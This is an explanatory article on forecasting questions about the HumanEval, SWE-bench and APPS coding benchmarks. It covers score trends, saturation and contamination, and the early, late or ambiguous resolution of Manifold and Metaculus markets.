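# Forecasting questions on HumanEval and SWE-bench: early resolution, replacement and annulment

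## HumanEval, SWE-bench and how forecasting questions about them end

HumanEval and SWE-bench are benchmarks for AI systems that write computer code. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with automatic marking, which lets researchers compare systems. OpenAI published HumanEval in 2021, and a group at Princeton and the University of Chicago published SWE-bench in 2023. AI companies use scores on such tests to promote new models, and other companies use them to choose tools, as Ganhotra (2026) observes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. The scores also attract forecasters, because a percentage on a public leaderboard looks impossible to dispute later.

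People on websites such as Metaculus and Manifold have predicted when AI systems would reach given scores on HumanEval and SWE-bench. Some questions were meant to stay open for decades, but AI systems passed the stated score within two years. Other questions were still open when researchers lost confidence in the benchmark.

### HumanEval

HumanEval consists of 164 short Python programming problems. Each problem gives the opening line of a function and an English description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. In one problem, the function must return the sum of all odd numbers in even positions in a list. Unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, decide whether the answer is right by running the function on known inputs and checking the results. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021) wrote the problems by hand because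 they had trained their models on a large part of GitHub, the main website for sharing code, which already held solutions to many existing exercises.

The usual HumanEval score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with a single attempt. More generally, pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts passes the tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

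pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random all fail. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, so a problem on which 50 of 200 attempts pass contributes 0.25. A forecasting question about "the HumanEval score" has to specify k, because the score depends heavily on it. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred.

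### SWE-bench and its subsets

Most HumanEval answers are a few lines long. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) wanted tasks closer to a programmer's ordinary work, so they built SWE-bench from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue (a user's bug report or feature request), that also changed the project's tests, and that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks, now often called SWE-bench Full.

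For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines. It must return a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The marking program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model does not see. One group failed before the human programmer's fix and passed after it. The other passed both before and after, and is used to check whether the patch has broken something else. A patch counts only if every test passes. The human fixes change about 33 lines on average, so most of the work is finding the right lines to change. In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Jimenez and colleagues also released SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks that are more self-contained, partly because they thought the full set might intimidate people with early systems.

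Tests written for one fix can reject a different fix that is also correct. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the hidden test requires a warning message with exact wording that appears nowhere in the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this example and describes how the company and the makers of SWE-bench tried to remove such tasks. A team of 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench Full. Three of them separately rated each task from 0 to 3 (most severe) for vagueness in the issue and for unfairness in the tests. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three reviewers gave it a 2 or higher on either scale.

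The review eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified, including as many as it could of those that would take more than an hour and picking the rest at random. Even so, the reviewers estimated that only 45 of the 500 would take an experienced engineer over an hour. The tasks are also unevenly spread across projects. The programmer Simon Willison lists 231 from Django and one from Flask, both of which are frameworks for building websites.

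GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, resolved 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Full and 33.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI conceded that an easier mix of tasks could explain part of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which is consistent with the removal of impossible ones. The size of the rise matters more to a forecaster than its cause, because a question that mentioned only "SWE-bench" could have had two answers in August 2024, one about twice the other.

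### Best scores from 2023 to 2026

No single organization has measured the whole rise in scores. For the later rows of the table, *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) gives a dated series that mixes developers' own figures with independent ones. *SWE-bench Verified*, from the website There's AI For That, and a comparison by the trade publication R&D World (2026) repeat scores that Anthropic reported for its own Claude models. The last row comes from the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard of Vals AI, an outside company that runs every model itself.

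| Date | Benchmark | System | Score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench Full | Claude 2 | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench Full | Top agent on the leaderboard | 20% | SWE-bench leaderboard, via OpenAI |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench Lite | Top agent on the leaderboard | 43% | SWE-bench leaderboard, via OpenAI |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4o | 33.2% | OpenAI |
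| October 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0% | Compiled by Kaliaperumal |
| August 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 | 74.9% | OpenAI, via Kaliaperumal |
| November 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | Anthropic, via There's An AI For That |
| April 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | Anthropic, via R&D World |
| June 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | Anthropic, via R&D World |
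| July 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | Vals AI |

The series ends at 97.0% because Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

Neighbouring rows are not fully comparable, because a score depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that lets the model search files, run commands and try again. OpenAI reports that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. Vals AI gives every model in its main comparison the same minimal scaffold, and its figures are often lower than the developers' own. Anthropic reports 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Vals AI reports 76.4%, so a question about whether the model would reach 80% would have had opposite answers depending on which figure counted. For Claude Fable 5, both report 95.0%.

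The set of tasks also varies a little. The research organisation Epoch AI, which runs its own tests, leaves out 16 tasks that do not work reliably on its computers. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks. The effect is usually small, but it could decide a question whose threshold is within a fraction of a point of the score.

### Saturation and contamination

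A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to its practical maximum that it no longer distinguishes between strong systems. The practical maximum is the highest score a correct solver could expect, which is below 100% when some tasks have faulty tests. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10% for SWE-bench Verified. If every such error blocked a correct answer, the practical maximum would be between 90 and 95%.

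Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into a measurement. They call a benchmark saturated when its best models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are also near the highest level that the evidence suggests is attainable. If the models are merely indistinguishable, they call the benchmark stagnated, since a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth scores with the noise to expect in that gap:

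R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index S approaches 1 as the gap between them shrinks relative to SE, and Akhtar and colleagues label values of 0.9 or higher "very high". The top five scores on Vals AI's list range from 97.0% to 95.4%. With the study's default settings, that 1.6-point gap gives S ≈ 0.92.

The label depends heavily on one of those settings. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating their results, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of tasks in the noise formula, which treats 500 tasks as about 22. With all 500 counted, S falls to about 0.17, which they would label "low". The simpler statistical test still supports calling the benchmark saturated, because even with all 500 tasks, a gap of 1.6 points is inside the 95% margin of roughly 2.4. Ofir Press, one of the makers of SWE-bench,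 called Verified saturated at 93.9% but added that developers below that score still had room for growth. He was commenting on the forum Hacker News under kmdupree's post *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, and they name HumanEval as a familiar example. The share with this level of saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five. The trend with age is not statistically significant, but the first figure alone suggests that a benchmark can saturate long before a forty-year forecasting question closes.

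Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. OpenAI, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before a test. They may not remember an answer word for word, but they will do better than students who never saw it. Contamination can raise a score above the practical maximum, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test with requirements that nobody could infer from the issue. A score of 97% on Verified is higher than Epoch AI's error estimate would suggest, possibly because of contamination or because the estimated error rate is too high.

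SWE-bench was open to contamination from the start because its issues and fixes are public. Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of it by comparing models' results on tasks from before 2023 with those on later tasks. When given the files that needed editing, Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, a small difference. Contamination was a greater concern with the models of 2026. In February of that year, after an audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark of longer tasks. Keeping test data private may not prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private test data, though only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

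### Forms of question and places to forecast

A forecasting question has resolution criteria, the written rules that decide its answer, and usually a resolution source, the page or organization whose figure is used to apply them. Questions about benchmarks mostly take one of three forms. A yes/no question might ask whether any AI system will score 90% by the end of next year. A date question asks when a system will first score 90%, and a score question asks for the best score as of a given day.

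Yes/no and date questions of this kind are threshold questions, because they set a level in advance. A single new model can settle them on any day. A yes/no question can resolve Yes early, but it normally can't resolve No until the deadline. A score question normally stays open until its date, however fast the scores rise.

On prediction markets such as Manifold, which runs mainly on play money, forecasters trade shares. In the simplest design, a Yes share pays one unit if the answer is Yes and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.70 roughly corresponds to a probability of 70%. Traders can sell before the question ends and take the profit or loss. Holding shares ties up their money, which makes a small expected gain in the distant future unattractive.

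On Metaculus, forecasters state a probability, or spread probability over a range of dates or scores, and can revise it while the question is open. The site combines these forecasts into a community prediction. Once the answer is known, a scoring formula gives more credit to forecasters who put more probability on what happened. Forecasters have no shares to sell before then, so they depend on the resolution for a score.

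### How a question can end

Suppose someone asks in 2030 whether any AI system will score 80% by 31 December 2034 on an invented benchmark, Patchwork-100, and names the benchmark's own leaderboard as the resolution source.

- The question ends on time if the deadline arrives and the resolver reads the answer from the leaderboard. For example, the best score on the last day is 74%, and the answer is No.
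- It ends early if something settles the answer before the deadline. A system scores 83% in March 2031, and the resolver enters Yes with more than three years left.
- It ends by substitution if the author or the site replaces the benchmark while the question is open and then resolves it on the new one. The makers of Patchwork-100 withdraw ten faulty tasks in 2032, the author rewrites the question to refer to the remaining 90, and a score of 81% on those brings a Yes.
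- It ends by fallback clause if the normal way of resolving fails and a rule written in advance supplies another. The leaderboard goes offline in 2033, and the original criteria direct the resolver to the highest score in a published paper.
- It ends by annulment, which Manifold calls N/A, if the resolver cancels it and no forecast counts. The leaderboard goes offline, the criteria contain no fallback, and nobody can establish the best score.
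- It remains unresolved if the deadline passes and nobody enters an answer. The author has left the site, no moderator steps in, and in 2036 the page still has no result.

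## HumanEval and APPS: passed thresholds and a lost leaderboard

HumanEval was one of the best-known coding benchmarks of the early 2020s, but forecasters seem to have ignored it. Searches of the forecasting sites Metaculus, Manifold, Hypermind, INFER and Good Judgment Open found no question that names it, though they could have missed one that was deleted or badly indexed.

The closest match is a market on CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems that DeepMind released. In Manifold's *When will a single model first achieve 10@k solve rate >= 90%*, traders bet on the year in which one model will solve 90% of the problems. The model may write any number of programs for each problem but submit at most ten. In March 2026 the market was still open, and more than half of the probability was on years that had already ended. Some of that probability may reflect stale prices, since few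 people trade in the market. Traders may also have thought that a model had already passed 90% but nobody had published the measurement.

### When HumanEval reached 90% and 95%

There is no real HumanEval question to follow, so we can work through a hypothetical one. In July 2021, when Codex scored 28.8%, someone could have asked how long it would take for an AI system to reach 90% with one attempt per problem. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the system would need 148 correct answers, because 147 is only 89.6%.

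L2MAC, a system that puts GPT-4 inside a larger program with its own memory and checks, solved exactly 148 problems. Papers With Code 2's *Code Generation on HumanEval*, a copy of an archived leaderboard, lists its score of 90.2% beside a paper dated 2 October 2023. The question would have stayed open for a little over two years. A question about models without such a program would probably have stayed open longer, since OpenAI had reported only 67% for GPT-4 in March 2023.

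A 95% threshold takes 156 correct answers. The date it was passed depends even more on what counts as an AI system, and two reasonable answers are about nine months apart. AgentCoder, in which several copies of GPT-4 write and test code together, passed 95% in a paper that OpenCodePapers' *Code Generation on MBPP* dates to 20 December 2023. For models working alone, Runloop's *HumanEval When Machines Learned to Code* gives 96.3% for o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024.

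Even the dates on the leaderboard are unreliable for this purpose. Each is the date a paper first appeared, and researchers often add results in later versions. The top row of the archived table lists DeepSeek-R1 at 100% in a paper dated 2 October 2024, but DeepSeek did not release that model until January 2025. A resolver who copied the date column would have dated the score more than three months before the model's release. The October and December 2023 dates could be too early for the same reason.

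| Date | System | HumanEval score, one attempt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Codex | 28.8% | Chen and colleagues |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 67% | OpenAI |
| October 2023 (paper) | L2MAC with GPT-4 | 90.2% | Papers With Code 2 |
| December 2023 (paper) | AgentCoder with GPT-4 | above 95% | Date from OpenCodePapers |
| September 2024 (release) | o1-preview | 96.3% | Runloop |

After that, scores had little room left to rise. In March 2026, the price-comparison site Price Per Token ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 first at 97.6%, followed by DeepSeek's R1 at 97.4% and many models at 97.0%. On 164 problems, 97.6% is 160 correct answers and 97.0% is 159, so the leader solved one more problem than most of its rivals.

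The trackers also list different records. The best score in LLM Stats' *HumanEval* was 95.1% in June 2026, while LLM Reference's *HumanEval* had 98.0% and the old archive has 100%. A question asking for the best score in mid-2026 would have needed to name one of these sources and specify whether scaffolds were allowed.

Some of HumanEval's problems also contain mistakes. The *EvalPlus Poster* (2023), from a project that added more tests to HumanEval, reports 18 defects in the benchmark's reference solutions, affecting 11% of the problems. One solution, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejects the 31st of every month because it is missing a pair of brackets. Such a defect doesn't necessarily lower the practical maximum, since a correct program fails only if one of HumanEval's tests checks the faulty case. Scores far above 89% suggest that most of the tests don't check these cases, or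 that models have learned the expected wrong answers.

There is no clear date on which the field abandoned HumanEval. OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified, but there seems to have been no similar announcement for HumanEval. Researchers were already criticizing its tests in 2023. *HumanEval, measured honestly*, a page on the leaderboard site CodeSOTA, calls the benchmark saturated and probably contaminated, and advises against using it to compare the strongest models. The page claims that every leading laboratory still cites it, however, and IBM published an introduction to it, Caballar and Stryker's *What is HumanEval?*, as recently as February 2026. Late 2024 is a fair estimate of when HumanEval stopped being informative about the best models, because o1-preview had solved all but six problems by then.

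### An APPS question that is still waiting

Forecasters did ask about APPS, another benchmark from 2021. It has 10,000 programming problems from practice and contest websites, sorted into introductory, interview and competition levels. As with HumanEval, a program must pass every test for its problem.

In August 2022 Metaculus opened *What will state-of-the-art top-1 accuracy on the APPS Benchmark*, a group of separate forecasts of the best scores on introductory problems in different years from 2022 to 2025. "Top-1" means that only one answer per problem counts. The question drew 43 participants. It closed to new forecasts on 29 September 2025 and was due to be resolved on 31 December, but in June 2026 its page still listed it as awaiting resolution.

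Metaculus resolved at least two of the yearly questions, probably those for 2022 and 2023. For the first, the median forecast was 11.9% and Metaculus recorded a result of 7.08%. For the second, the median was 42.5% and the recorded result was 54.5%, just inside the middle half of the forecasts (32.9% to 54.6%). On these figures, forecasters were somewhat too optimistic about the first year and too cautious about the second.

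The archived APPS leaderboard would have given a different result. OpenCodePapers' *Code Generation on APPS* includes a paper on a method called CodeT, dated 21 July 2022, a month before the Metaculus question opened. In it, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scores 31.92% on introductory problems, and 47.3% with CodeT, which has the model write its own tests and uses them to choose among many attempts. If 7.08% is the result for 2022, it was less than a quarter of the 31.92% already published. The forecasters were far too pessimistic if measured against 47.3%.

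The 54.5% isn't in the archive either. The nearest entry is 54.26% for the smaller MoTCoder model, and the larger one has 68.44% with the same paper date, December 2023. The leaderboard may have looked different when Metaculus resolved the forecasts, because people could add results later. The resolver may also have used another source, or rules that excluded some of these systems.

Copies of the archive do not fully agree. Papers With Code 2's *Code Generation on APPS* omits the 47.3% result and a later result of 29.3%. Both have a percent sign in the OpenCodePapers copy, while the nearby scores that Papers With Code 2 includes do not. The program that imported the data may have skipped entries with a percent sign. A resolver who relied on the Papers With Code 2 copy for 2022 would have entered 31.92% instead of 47.3%.

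The archived figure available for the end of 2025 is 87.2%. It comes from a November 2024 paper on LPW, a procedure in which GPT-4o plans a solution before writing it. In March 2025, Metaculus was displaying a forecast of 91.6% for the APPS question. Entering 87.2% would be defensible if the rules called for the last figure on the leaderboard, but it would be a poor estimate of what AI systems could do in December 2025, because GPT-4o was then more than a year and a half old.

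### The end of Papers With Code

The archived tables come from Papers With Code, a website that linked machine-learning papers to their code and ranked their results. Meta, which owned the site, closed it on 24 or 25 July 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*. The site had about 1,500 leaderboards, according to Coursera's *Papers With Code*. The site's address now leads to a list of popular papers on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, but CodeSOTA notes that the leaderboards did not move there.

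The old data is still public, so the closure barely affected questions about earlier years. A question about the best score on 31 December 2025 was harder to resolve, because that required a record of the last five months of the year. In June 2026 a Hugging Face engineer who signs as Niels described an attempt to revive the site. AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and Niels checks the results. At that point the project covered only some prominent papers, chosen because Niels already knew their results were among the best.

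The closure of Papers With Code may be why the APPS question is unresolved, but this has not been established. The timing fits, and the site was an obvious place to look up a "state-of-the-art" score. A similar question, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), about a benchmark of mathematics problems, was due on 29 August 2025 and still had no final result in October. By contrast, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (2021) resolved on its due date, 1 January 2025, while Papers With Code was still running. The community had forecast 95%, and the result was 94.8%.

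Neither of the APPS results that Metaculus entered matches the archive, which casts some doubt on the idea that the resolver read them off that leaderboard. The APPS question closed early, two months after the site went down, but the shutdown may not be the reason. The late MATH question closed to forecasts on 29 June 2025, almost a month before the shutdown, so early closing may just have been how these groups worked. The delay in resolving could equally be because the resolver hasn't got round to it.

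APPS can still be measured even though its leaderboard has ended. UK Government BEIS's *APPS* provides software that runs the problems and marks the answers. A resolver doing a new run would still have to choose a method, and the choice matters a great deal. That page cites a score of 34.97% for GPT-4 on introductory problems, while the archived leaderboard lists 26.04% for CodeSim, which also uses GPT-4. If a question asks for the best published score, a resolver's own run might not count.

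### An 80% question that can run until 2081

Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level coding problems* (2021) also requires the AI to succeed on its "first try". The question opened in June 2021 and closes in June 2081. The long horizon was understandable, since large models in work from 2021 had success rates in the low single digits on contest problems, according to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022).

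By March 2025 the median forecast was 2027. On Metaculus it was 8 April 2027 in early July and 5 April later that month. The lower quartile was in July 2025, so about a quarter of the probability was on dates no later than that month. A panel beside RyanBeck's *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (2024) shows that by October the median had moved later, to 26 May 2027.

The Metaculus median moved slightly later just after AI systems achieved very strong results on problems from the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a competition for university teams. In September 2025, according to company accounts quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, though it needed nine submissions for the hardest, and Google's solved 10. The best human team solved 11. The median may have moved only because each month without a resolution rules out some early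 dates, and the question had gained just two forecasters since March.

Whether OpenAI's result satisfies the question depends on what "first try" means. If OpenAI solved the other 11 problems on the first submission, the success rate was 92%. But several models generated candidate solutions, and one of them picked which to submit. Under pass@1, choosing the best of several programs doesn't count as one try.

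The larger uncertainty is which problems count. The question appeared about a month after the APPS paper, and "competition" is the name of APPS's hardest level, so the question's author may have meant that benchmark. The best score at that level on HyperAI's *Code Generation On Apps* is 34.8%, again from LPW with GPT-4o. Wizwand, an automated tracker, lists 38%. By these scores, AI systems are less than halfway to the threshold.

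Live contest results suggest that the ability named in the title is well established. *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* reports that an OpenAI system solved all five algorithmic problems at the 2026 AtCoder competition, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The 80% question was still open on Metaculus in October 2025 and seems not to have resolved since.

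### Why the reports dry up

The APPS figures are probably low because of what researchers choose to publish. Laboratories report benchmark scores mainly to show that a new model is better than the last one. If a model already solves 159 of HumanEval's 164 problems, its successor can gain at most five, and one or two of those could be luck. Laboratories therefore have reason to announce results on harder benchmarks instead, and leaderboards that copy their figures from papers then get fewer new entries from the strongest models.

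The effect is visible in the trackers. In June 2026, CodeSOTA listed only three models for APPS. LLM Stats' best HumanEval score that month, 95.1%, was lower than the figure Runloop gives for o1-preview, a model from 2024. The lower score doesn't mean that AI systems had become worse at writing short Python functions.

Reporting doesn't stop altogether. Price Per Token lists HumanEval scores for 75 models, taken from a company called LayerLens, and LLM Reference includes a small open model whose maker still reports its score. Weaker models have more room to improve on an easy test, so their developers have more reason to run it. But a question about the best score depends on the strongest models.

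A threshold well below the practical maximum is fairly safe, because systems pass it while laboratories are still competing for the record. A question about reaching 90% on HumanEval would have resolved in 2023. A question about the best score on a distant date is riskier, since researchers may have lost interest in the benchmark by then. The hardest level of APPS shows that researchers can stop reporting results before a threshold is reached, even when published scores are far from the maximum. They may abandon the whole benchmark as its easier levels become saturated. The AlphaCode paper also found that existing contest datasets, including APPS, had too few tests, which can let wrong programs pass.

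Contests are easier to write questions about because they supply new problems and official results on a regular schedule. RyanBeck's question on whether an AI would win a Codeforces contest in 2024 resolved No five days after its deadline. qumeric's *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI)?* (2022) could have stayed open until the end of 2079. It resolved to 3 February 2025, almost ten months before the community's median forecast.

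## Manifold markets on the original SWE-bench, 2023 to 2024

Unlike HumanEval, SWE-bench attracted traders on Manifold early, when the best system solved about 2% of its tasks. In their markets, they called it "SWE-bench" because only one version existed. After Lite came out in March 2024 and Verified in August, the name in these older markets could mean any of three benchmarks.

### At least X% without assistance, by 2028

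Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench without any assistance, by 2028?* has a yes/no question for each value of X. "Without assistance" means nobody tells the model which files to edit. The description gives the best unassisted score as 1.96%, so the market probably opened between October 2023, when Jimenez and colleagues published that figure, and March 2024, when the company Cognition announced a much higher one.

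Cognition's programming agent, Devin, had solved 13.86% of the tasks it tried, enough to meet the 4% and 8% thresholds. One trader called the score misleading because Cognition had used a small subset that contained only pull requests. Another pointed out that every SWE-bench task comes from a pull request. Cognition had chosen the subset at random. In the sister market, Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench WITH assistance, by 2028?*, a trader quoted the company's statement that it had sampled 25% of the tasks, and noted that GPT-4's score on the official leaderboard came from a sample of the same size. A quarter of 2,294 tasks is about 570, which gives a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so sampling error alone was very unlikely to have raised a true score below 8% to 13.86%.

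The creator promised to resolve the two thresholds after a few days, once the result looked legitimate. Judging by the age of the comments, the creator resolved them about six months later, after a trader's reminder. By then the top agent on SWE-bench Full had reached 20%, which also met the 16% threshold. The 16% threshold was still open in April 2025, trading at 99%.

Every threshold from 32% to 90% traded between 93% and 97% that month, and the 95% threshold traded at 89%. These prices were inconsistent, because reaching 60% was priced at 97% and reaching 50% at only 95%, although a system that reaches 60% has also reached 50%. A trader could have bought Yes on 50% for 0.95 and No on 60% for 0.03, spending 0.98 for a guaranteed return of at least 1. But the gain of about 2% might not have arrived until the end of 2027, and buying the shares would have moved the prices against the trader.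 Few people would bother, so small errors like this can persist for years.

The prices make more sense if traders were thinking of Verified, where the best systems had already passed 60%. For Full, they look far too high. If the tests for even 6% of Full's tasks reject correct answers, a system that solved every task correctly would probably score below 95%. OpenAI's reviewers had found serious problems in most of the tasks they checked.

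The market's web address contains "_deleted_" where Manifold normally puts the creator's username. This seems to mean that the creator's account is gone, while the market and its shares still exist. In the eight days after the first set of April prices, trading volume rose slightly and the price for 95% fell from 89% to 80%. The address of Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have fewer parameters than GPT-4?* also contains "_deleted_". A trader there noticed that the creator's account had disappeared and asked "What now?", but people could still trade in that market in March 2026. Manifold rarely removes markets, and a commenter on *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement* could recall deletions only for breaches of the site's guidelines.

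If a market's creator is inactive, Manifold's rules let a volunteer moderator resolve it when the answer is obvious, as it is for the 16% threshold. If an event seems to meet the criteria but their meaning is unclear, moderators first try to reach the creator. If they can't, three moderators must agree unanimously on an interpretation, or the market resolves N/A.

A moderator could well have to decide the 95% threshold. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on Verified in June 2026, so a moderator who accepts Verified would resolve the question Yes. One who insists on Full could cite the market's comments, which describe SWE-bench as 2,294 tasks, and the SWE-bench website, which still uses the plain name for the full set. The website is less useful for deciding whether a result was assisted, because it now lists six sets of results and labels none of them "assisted" or "unassisted". Manifold's *AI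 resolves at least X% on SWE-bench assistance, by 2025?* relied on that division of the leaderboard, and it didn't name a subset either.

### OpenAI's next major model

Matthew Barnett, who also wrote the MATH question on Metaculus, asked about a single future model. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) achieve over 50% resolution rate* counts a model as the next major one if it meets any of these conditions:

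- OpenAI's staff consistently call it "GPT-4.5" or "GPT-5".
- A credible source estimates that its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations.
- More than 70% of Barnett's Twitter followers consider it GPT-4's successor, if Barnett runs a poll.

The market resolves Yes if OpenAI publishes a score above 50.0% for that model "under standard testing conditions". Only the first published result counts. This rule prevents traders from waiting for a better scaffold but leaves the choice of scaffold to OpenAI. One trader asked whether any scaffold would count if OpenAI published the result. Another sold their No shares and cited Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. That trader hoped the makers of SWE-bench would collect new tasks or keep some hidden.

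OpenAI also chose which benchmark to report. It released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, and *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) gave a score of 38.0% on Verified and none on Full. It released GPT-5 that August, and *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* gave a score of 74.9%, again on Verified. The answer therefore depends on two choices that Barnett's rules left open.

| Model that counts as "next major" | If a Verified score is acceptable | If only Full is acceptable |
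|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | No, at 38.0% | No score in the announcement |
| GPT-5 | Yes, at 74.9% | No score in the announcement |

A resolver could try to estimate the missing scores on Full, because it includes all 500 Verified tasks. A model needs to solve 1,148 of Full's 2,294 tasks to exceed 50%. GPT-4.5 solved about 190 of the Verified tasks, so it would need 958 of the other 1,794, or 53%. It solved only 38% of the Verified tasks, which reviewers had judged fair, so No is a safe answer for GPT-4.5 on either benchmark. GPT-5 solved the equivalent of 375 Verified tasks and would need 43% of the others. It might have done that, but the calculation isn't enough to resolve a market. Under a strict reading of the rule about the first published result, the market would stay unresolved until OpenAI published a score on Full, which it had no plans to do.

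On a literal reading, GPT-4.5 is the model that counts, because it came first and OpenAI called it by one of the two names in the rules. The condition about computation doesn't favour GPT-5 either, since GPT-5 took less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. On that reading, the market should have resolved No in February 2025. But it was still open in July, when 15 people had traded in it and the price was 65%, down from 75% earlier, when there were 13 traders. Either the traders didn't think GPT-4.5 counted, or most of them had stopped paying attention.

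The resolution of a related market soon supported those who were waiting for GPT-5. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 74% accuracy* uses the same definition of the next major model, but is about GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.5 had scored 71.4% on GPQA, so the market would have resolved No if GPT-4.5 had counted as the next major model. It resolved Yes on 28 August 2025, after a trader pointed to GPT-5's performance. If the SWE-bench market followed that precedent and accepted a Verified score, it would resolve Yes too.

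Traders had also disagreed about which model counted, and this caused at least as much trouble as the name of the benchmark. In Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 70% accuracy*, one trader wanted to resolve the question based on o1, which had scored 78.3%. Another answered that o1 was not a major release under the rules, and that GPT-4o might be one if Barnett's followers voted for it.

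### Over 50% in 2024

Manifold's *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench* was a small market, with 16 traders and a deadline at the end of 2024. After Verified appeared, the creator asked traders how they felt about changing the question to refer to Verified explicitly, arguing that a perfect score was possible on Verified but not on Full.

The change would go ahead unless a majority of traders objected, in which case the market would stay on Full. The creator then added that "to make it fairer, it should be a majority of people voting NO." This could mean that more than half of the votes must be against the change, or that only traders who had bet No would decide, since people on Manifold also call betting No "voting No". The second reading fits the word "fairer" better, because an easier benchmark would hurt the traders who had bet No.

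The page shows neither a tally nor any replies to the proposal. The market resolved No on 1 January 2025, which is the best evidence of which benchmark the creator used, because the answer on Verified would have been Yes. Neubig and Wang (2024) reported in *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1* on 1 November that their agent solved 53% of the tasks in Verified, above the market's threshold, and 41.7% of those in Lite, below it. By 28 December the agent was only third on the Verified leaderboard, according to *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024). Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?* gives the last known score of 2024 as about 62.2%.

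| Benchmark | Tasks needed to exceed 50% | Highest 2024 score reported here | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Full | 1,148 of 2,294 | 20% in August (OpenAI) | No |
| SWE-bench Lite | 151 of 300 | 43% in August (OpenAI) | Probably No |
| SWE-bench Verified | 251 of 500 | about 62.2% by December (Manifold) | Yes |

The figures for Full and Lite date from almost five months before the deadline. On Full, the best score would have had to rise to two and a half times its level in that time. Lite is less certain, because 22 more solved tasks would have been enough, and this market's resolution does not show whether any system solved that many.

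The Yes answer for Verified holds despite a known problem with the marking. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found 36 SWE-bench tasks with tests too weak to catch certain wrong patches, and 345 wrong patches that had counted as passes. Corrections affected 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard. If all 36 tasks were in Verified and the leading system had passed every one wrongly, its score would fall by 7.2 points, to 55.0%. A correction of that size would bring the OpenHands score of 53% below 50%.

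### Letting traders vote on the rule

In its *Guidance for running a market*, Manifold expects creators to clarify criteria that are too vague or that events have made unworkable. Neither condition quite applied to the 2024 market. SWE-bench Full still existed, and the creator's offer to "leave it" at Full suggests that everyone was already supposed to be betting on that benchmark, so moving to Verified would have changed the bet.

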